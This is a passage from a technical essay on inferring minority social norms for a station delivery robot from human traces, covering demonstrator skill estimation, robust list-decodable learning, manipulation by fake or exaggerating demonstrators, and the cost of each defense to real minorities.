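The audit should therefore report each group's results and size. Matching the population's overall choices is not enough either. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' rates matches the overall share of 50% exactly but is badly wrong about both groups.

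The results for small groups also need margins of error. If a model is right about five people out of six, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. This makes the worst group's score unreliable. Even if the model is 90% accurate for each of ten groups of six, there is a 70% chance that it gets two or more people wrong in at least one group. The designers should test the model on new people from the worst group before they conclude that it fails that group.

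These results cover only groups that the designers know about. To find out what the system would miss, they can plant a small group with a known norm. They would take real traces, alter six people's routes to avoid some ordinary patch of floor, and run the whole procedure from sampling to the robot's final route. Repeating this with different people and group sizes shows how small a group can be before the system usually loses it. The limit would be about four people in 200 under ideal conditions, based on the BIC calculation.

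The test should include harder cases, in which the planted members hide their norm half the time or follow it only in rare situations. The designers should also run it with no planted group to learn how often the system finds a norm that isn't there. Even if the system recovers a planted group, other small groups it finds may not be genuine, since a few people acting together could produce the same pattern in the data.

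The last step is to ask members of the group to review the result. Ding and colleagues had 13 raters rank answers by how well they suited a described person, but that is not the same as asking the people described. Worshippers can say whether the inferred boundary is in the right place, whether the norm applies outside services and whether a quiet robot would bother them. The designers should find reviewers through the congregation instead of contacting people the model has classified as members. Using the model's list would leave out everyone it had missed and could reveal the religion of people who had chosen to hide it.

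## Careless, dishonest and duplicated demonstrators

Six people who always walk around the prayer area could be worshippers, travelers who haven't found the short way, or people from a rival delivery firm who want the robot to waste time. The usual protection against bad data is to give unusual data less weight, but small groups need their data to get more weight. If the robot's designers discarded the 5% of people who behave least like the rest, they would remove 10 of 200 people, probably including all six, whatever their reason for the detour.

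### Estimating skill

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, present a method, ILEED, that learns one policy for everybody along with each demonstrator's skill. It treats a person's behavior as a mixture of the best policy and random choice:

P(action | situation, person) = ρ · π*(action | situation) + (1 − ρ) / (number of actions)

Here π* is the best policy and ρ is the person's expertise, from 0 to 1. Expertise can depend on the situation, so one demonstrator can be good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming. The method looks for the policy and expertise levels that make the recorded actions most probable. It needs a record of which traces came from the same person, but it doesn't need ratings of the demonstrators.

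In one simulated test, nine of ten demonstrators acted almost at random in a grid with obstacles. ILEED's policy scored 0.91 out of a maximum of about 1, and ordinary imitation scored 0.18. Beliaev and colleagues also divided online chess players into five bands by rating, and ILEED's estimates of their expertise rose with each band, although only from 0.921 to 0.933.

### How a norm becomes a lack of skill

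ILEED assumes one best policy from which people depart at random. Suppose the designers apply it to many trips by the 80 people who detour 12% of the time and the 20 who detour 98% of the time. If the best policy is to cross, the model cannot give anyone a detour rate above 50%, the rate for someone with an expertise of 0. It therefore rates the 20 as completely unskilled and ignores their behavior. This is worse for the 20 than pooling, because pooling reproduces the hall's 29% detour rate, while ILEED's best policy would detour 12% of the time or less.

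The model also gives more weight to consistent demonstrators. Once the minority's share passes 35%, the likelihood is higher if the minority are the experts and everyone else is incompetent, because the minority's choices are less random. For the same reason, a single good demonstrator could outweigh nine others in the grid test. If those nine had consistently followed another norm, ILEED would probably have learned that norm instead.

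Letting expertise vary by situation helps check whether a demonstrator is acting randomly. If someone scores badly only near the prayer area and takes the detour there nearly every time, their behavior there is probably not random.

Later methods allow for errors that are not random. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person a bias ε in the reward weights as well as a consistency β:

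rᵢ(s, a) = (θ + εᵢ) · φ(s, a)

The shared weights θ stand for the true reward. This model can correctly describe the minority as consistent people whose penalty is 6 higher than everyone else's, but it still treats the difference as an error. The traces don't show whose error it is, because they would fit just as well if the true penalty were 6 and the majority's were 6 too low. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true weights are among those that fit best, but not that they are the only ones. Designers who use this method should therefore keep the individual biases and check whether they form groups.

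Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, assume that every demonstrator mixes the same two policies, one optimal and one not, in different proportions. A classifier predicts which demonstrator produced each action. Because the demonstrators differ only in their proportions, the method can convert these predictions into a score for how likely each action is to be optimal. It uses the scores to update the proportions, then repeats the process. In one set of tests, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behavior was optimal, yet the learned policy did about as well as one trained on the optimal behavior alone.

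Pan and colleagues ask an expert to label a few actions because the data are enough to separate the two policies but not to determine which one is optimal. In principle, one label is enough. In the station hall, the two policies would be crossing and going around, and the expert's label would depend on whether the expert was a commuter or a worshipper.

Outside information about skill can reveal a second norm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) assumes that one demonstrator is optimal and that each of the others loses at most a known amount of reward. Suppose the optimal demonstrator crosses when the detour would lose 2 units of reward, so any shared penalty for crossing is at most 2. Another person, who loses at most 0.5 through mistakes, still goes around when the detour loses 4. If they differed only in skill, the penalty would have to be at least 3.5. No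 single penalty meets both conditions, so the designers should look for another explanation, such as a second norm.

### Returning a list instead of one answer

Unskilled demonstrators make honest errors, but someone can also invent traces. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study what a system can learn when only a fraction α of its data is real and the rest could be anything. If α is one-half, the fake data could be a copy of the real data with a different average, and no method could tell which half is real, though a method could return both averages.

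They call a problem list-decodable if an efficient method can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. For estimating an average, the list needs about 1/α entries, where α is the fraction of the data that is real, so it needs about five if a fifth is real. Their method gives each data point its own estimate and limits how far the estimates can spread. Fake data that resemble the real data can shift the result only slightly, while any that would shift it more also increase the spread, which lets the method find and remove them. It then clusters the remaining estimates and reports one answer for each cluster.

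This suits minority norms better than discarding unusual people, because a small group's norm can stay on the list. Charikar and colleagues apply the idea to mixtures by treating one group's data as real and everyone else's as fake. The method works poorly when a fake cluster lies close to a real one, because it must either merge the two or risk splitting the real one.

The list doesn't show which answer is right, so Charikar and colleagues propose using a small set of verified data to choose one. The number of verified points needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that some guarantees hold even when most crowd workers are adversarial, at least for learning simple threshold rules. The selected answer can still be inaccurate if every candidate is. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies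 this weakness in earlier methods and studies how to make the lists more accurate.

To test a candidate norm, the designers need verified people from the group that supposedly holds it. If they verify ten people at random and a group makes up 2% of the hall, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten belongs to it. The verified data would then support the majority's norm and count against a real minority norm.

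### When fakes outnumber a real group

A hall can contain several real norms, so the designers need a list that includes all of them. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, study this problem when there is more fabricated data than data from the smallest real group. The fabricated data can then imitate several groups of that size. To include every real group, the list must have at least

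k + ε / w

entries, where k is the number of real groups, ε is the fabricated share of the data and w is the smallest real group's share. Suppose 88% of the records come from the majority, 2% from a minority and 10% from fakes. The list needs at least 2 + 0.10 / 0.02 = 7 entries. One is the majority's norm, and the other six have equal support in the data, but only one of them is real.

Dmitriev and colleagues give an algorithm whose list is close to this minimum length. If the real groups are far enough apart, it estimates each one about as well as if the data contained only that group and the fabricated data. But the designers must set a minimum group size in advance. With 10% fabricated data, a minimum of 5% adds about two entries to the list and a minimum of 1% adds about ten. A low minimum protects smaller groups but leaves more candidates to investigate.

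The guarantees apply to estimating cluster averages, not to fitting reward functions. But the argument about imitation applies to any traces, because a fabricated trace can be identical to a real one.

### How many fake people change the robot's route

In the earlier hall example, 80 majority members and 20 minority members each make one trip. Someone who wants the robot to go around the prayer area could add fake people who always take the detour.

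Under the pooled norm, the robot changes its route once half of all trips are detours. About 29 of the 100 trips are already detours, so this takes 42 fake people who each add one detour, because (29.2 + 42) / 142 is just over 50%.

If the designers instead average the penalties of the types, the result depends on the penalty they credit to the fakes. With f fake people and a claimed penalty of c, the robot goes around when

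(20 · 6 + f · c) / (100 + f) > 2

| Claimed penalty | Fake people needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 21 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 22 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 |

A single trip does not reveal the size of a penalty, so larger claims would have to come from a survey or from trips with longer detours. Even at a penalty of 6, manipulating the average of the types takes half as many fake demonstrators as manipulating a pooled fit. An and Du list modeling differences in people's preferences as a possible defense against manipulation, but here it makes manipulation easier. A pooled fit barely responds to strong objections, which also limits the effect of exaggerated ones.

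Under the max-min rule, a group's size has no effect once the system recognizes the group, and as few as four people in 200 can be enough for recognition if each makes three trips. In a hall where nobody minds crossing, a fake group that claims a penalty above 2 makes the robot take the detour. In the 80–20 hall, a fake group that claims to lose more than 6 from the detour sends the robot back through the people praying.

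Fake demonstrators can also hide a norm. In a hall split 50–50, the robot goes around under both the pooled norm and the average. Only 11 fake people who always cross are needed to reverse the pooled choice, but reversing the average takes 51 people with no penalty.

Careless people who choose at random have less effect. They take the detour half the time, as someone with a penalty of 2 would, so they pull both estimates toward 2 but never past it. Distracted people who always take the short way are a bigger problem, because they have the same effect as fakes who always cross.

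### People who exaggerate

Real people can also manipulate the result by misreporting what they want. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give an example with two people. One option gives each of them 0.5, and the other gives the first person 0.75 and the second nothing. The first option has the higher total, but if the first person pretends to dislike what the second person wants, the second option is chosen instead.

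A method is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that neither max-min training nor a method that maximizes average reward is strategyproof. In the worst case, one strategic person can make the policy from the average-reward method almost worthless to the group as a whole.

They prove that with k people, any method that prevents this completely (a strategyproof method) can do k times worse than the best policy. The proof relies on a classic result about voting, that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. A hall with only two routes avoids the problem, since a majority vote between them gives nobody a reason to lie. But someone could still add fake voters, and in the 80–20 hall, 61 of them would give the minority's route a majority.

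Their compromise is to fit each person's reward weights separately and take the median for each feature. To allow for estimation error, the method then chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data. If d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly as √(d/n). The loss compared with the best policy is at most about

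√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

times constants that depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. The second term makes large groups expensive. If the number of people doubles, each person has to answer four times as many questions to keep that term the same. The guarantees also require that policies can vary every feature independently.

The median has a more serious drawback for a minority. In the 80–20 hall the median penalty is 0, and it stays 0 until the minority makes up half the hall. The first term of the bound treats the median as close to the average when there are many people. That is reasonable if opinions spread evenly around a center, but in this hall the median is 0 and the average is 1.2, however many people the designers observe. The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people object, but this means it also ignores how strongly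 the worshippers really do object.

### Duplicated options

Duplicates can distort a pooled norm even if everyone is honest. Halpern and colleagues discuss sets of options that contain near-copies, such as several paraphrases of one chatbot answer. Pooling ranks options by their average win rate, so the number of copies affects the result.

In the earlier example of the hall with three routes, 60 people rank them straight, edge, detour and 40 rank them edge, detour, straight. The edge route wins under pooling. If the software records four slightly different straight paths as separate options, the straight route wins, although nobody's preferences have changed.

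Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia and others that weights each option by the share of the space of possible options that lies closer to it than to any other option. Near-copies then split one region between them. The method multiplies each comparison by the weights of both options. If preferences change smoothly from one option to the next, adding a near-copy barely changes the learned scores.

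The guarantee depends on how similarity is measured. A measure based on distance might treat the straight route and the edge route as near-copies because they are only two meters apart, even though a worshipper may find the straight route intrusive and the edge route acceptable.

This fix handles duplicated options but not duplicated demonstrators. Giving less weight to people who behave alike would be a bad way to remove fake demonstrators, because members of a group with a strong norm also behave alike.

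### What each defense costs a real minority

| Defense | What it limits | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | one person posing as many | members who are afraid to identify themselves |
| Cap on claimed intensity | a few people making enormous claims | people whose objection really is that strong |
| Minimum group size | very small invented groups | real groups below the minimum |
| Outside evidence | groups that exist only in the data | groups whose norms are new, informal or hidden |

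Verifying identities is the most direct way to keep out fake people, though it doesn't stop real people from agreeing to lie. It can also change who takes part. If 40 of 100 people have the norm, the average penalty is 2.4 and the robot goes around. If half of those 40 refuse to register, the average falls to 1.5 and the robot crosses. An independent body could check that each person is real and give the designers only a code for each person.

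A cap on intensity prevents one person from deciding the outcome with an extreme claim. Under averaging, it takes 21 fake demonstrators to change the route with a cap of 6, and 61 with a cap of 4. But with the lower cap, a real minority would have to make up more than half the hall to change the route, instead of a third. Under max-min, a fake group can still force the detour if the cap is above 2, while a cap below 2 would also prevent the real worshippers from getting it.

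**A minimum group size** of 10% means that a fake group needs 12 members to qualify in a hall of 100 real people. It also excludes a real group of 3%, however strong the evidence for its norm. Attackers can even use the rule to exclude a larger real group, since adding 101 fake people who cross would push the 20 worshippers below the minimum.

Outside evidence is the best way to distinguish a real norm from an invented one. A congregation may publish service times, and people at the prayer area may object when someone walks through. The designers can also ask members separately what they expect of one another. All this is harder to fake than trips. But a new or secretive group may have little such evidence, and nobody asks the majority to prove that it doesn't mind people walking through. The designers should therefore look for the evidence themselves instead of requiring the group to supply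 it.

They can use the audit for small groups to measure how often any of these defenses removes a real one.

The robot also needs a rule to follow while the designers investigate. When one worshipper is present, the detour is better if the probability that the norm is real exceeds one-third, the same threshold as for a customer whose norm is uncertain. The designers can let the robot avoid the area for a limited time. They should ask for stronger evidence before accepting a norm that would burden other people more, such as one that stopped the robot from delivering to part of the station.
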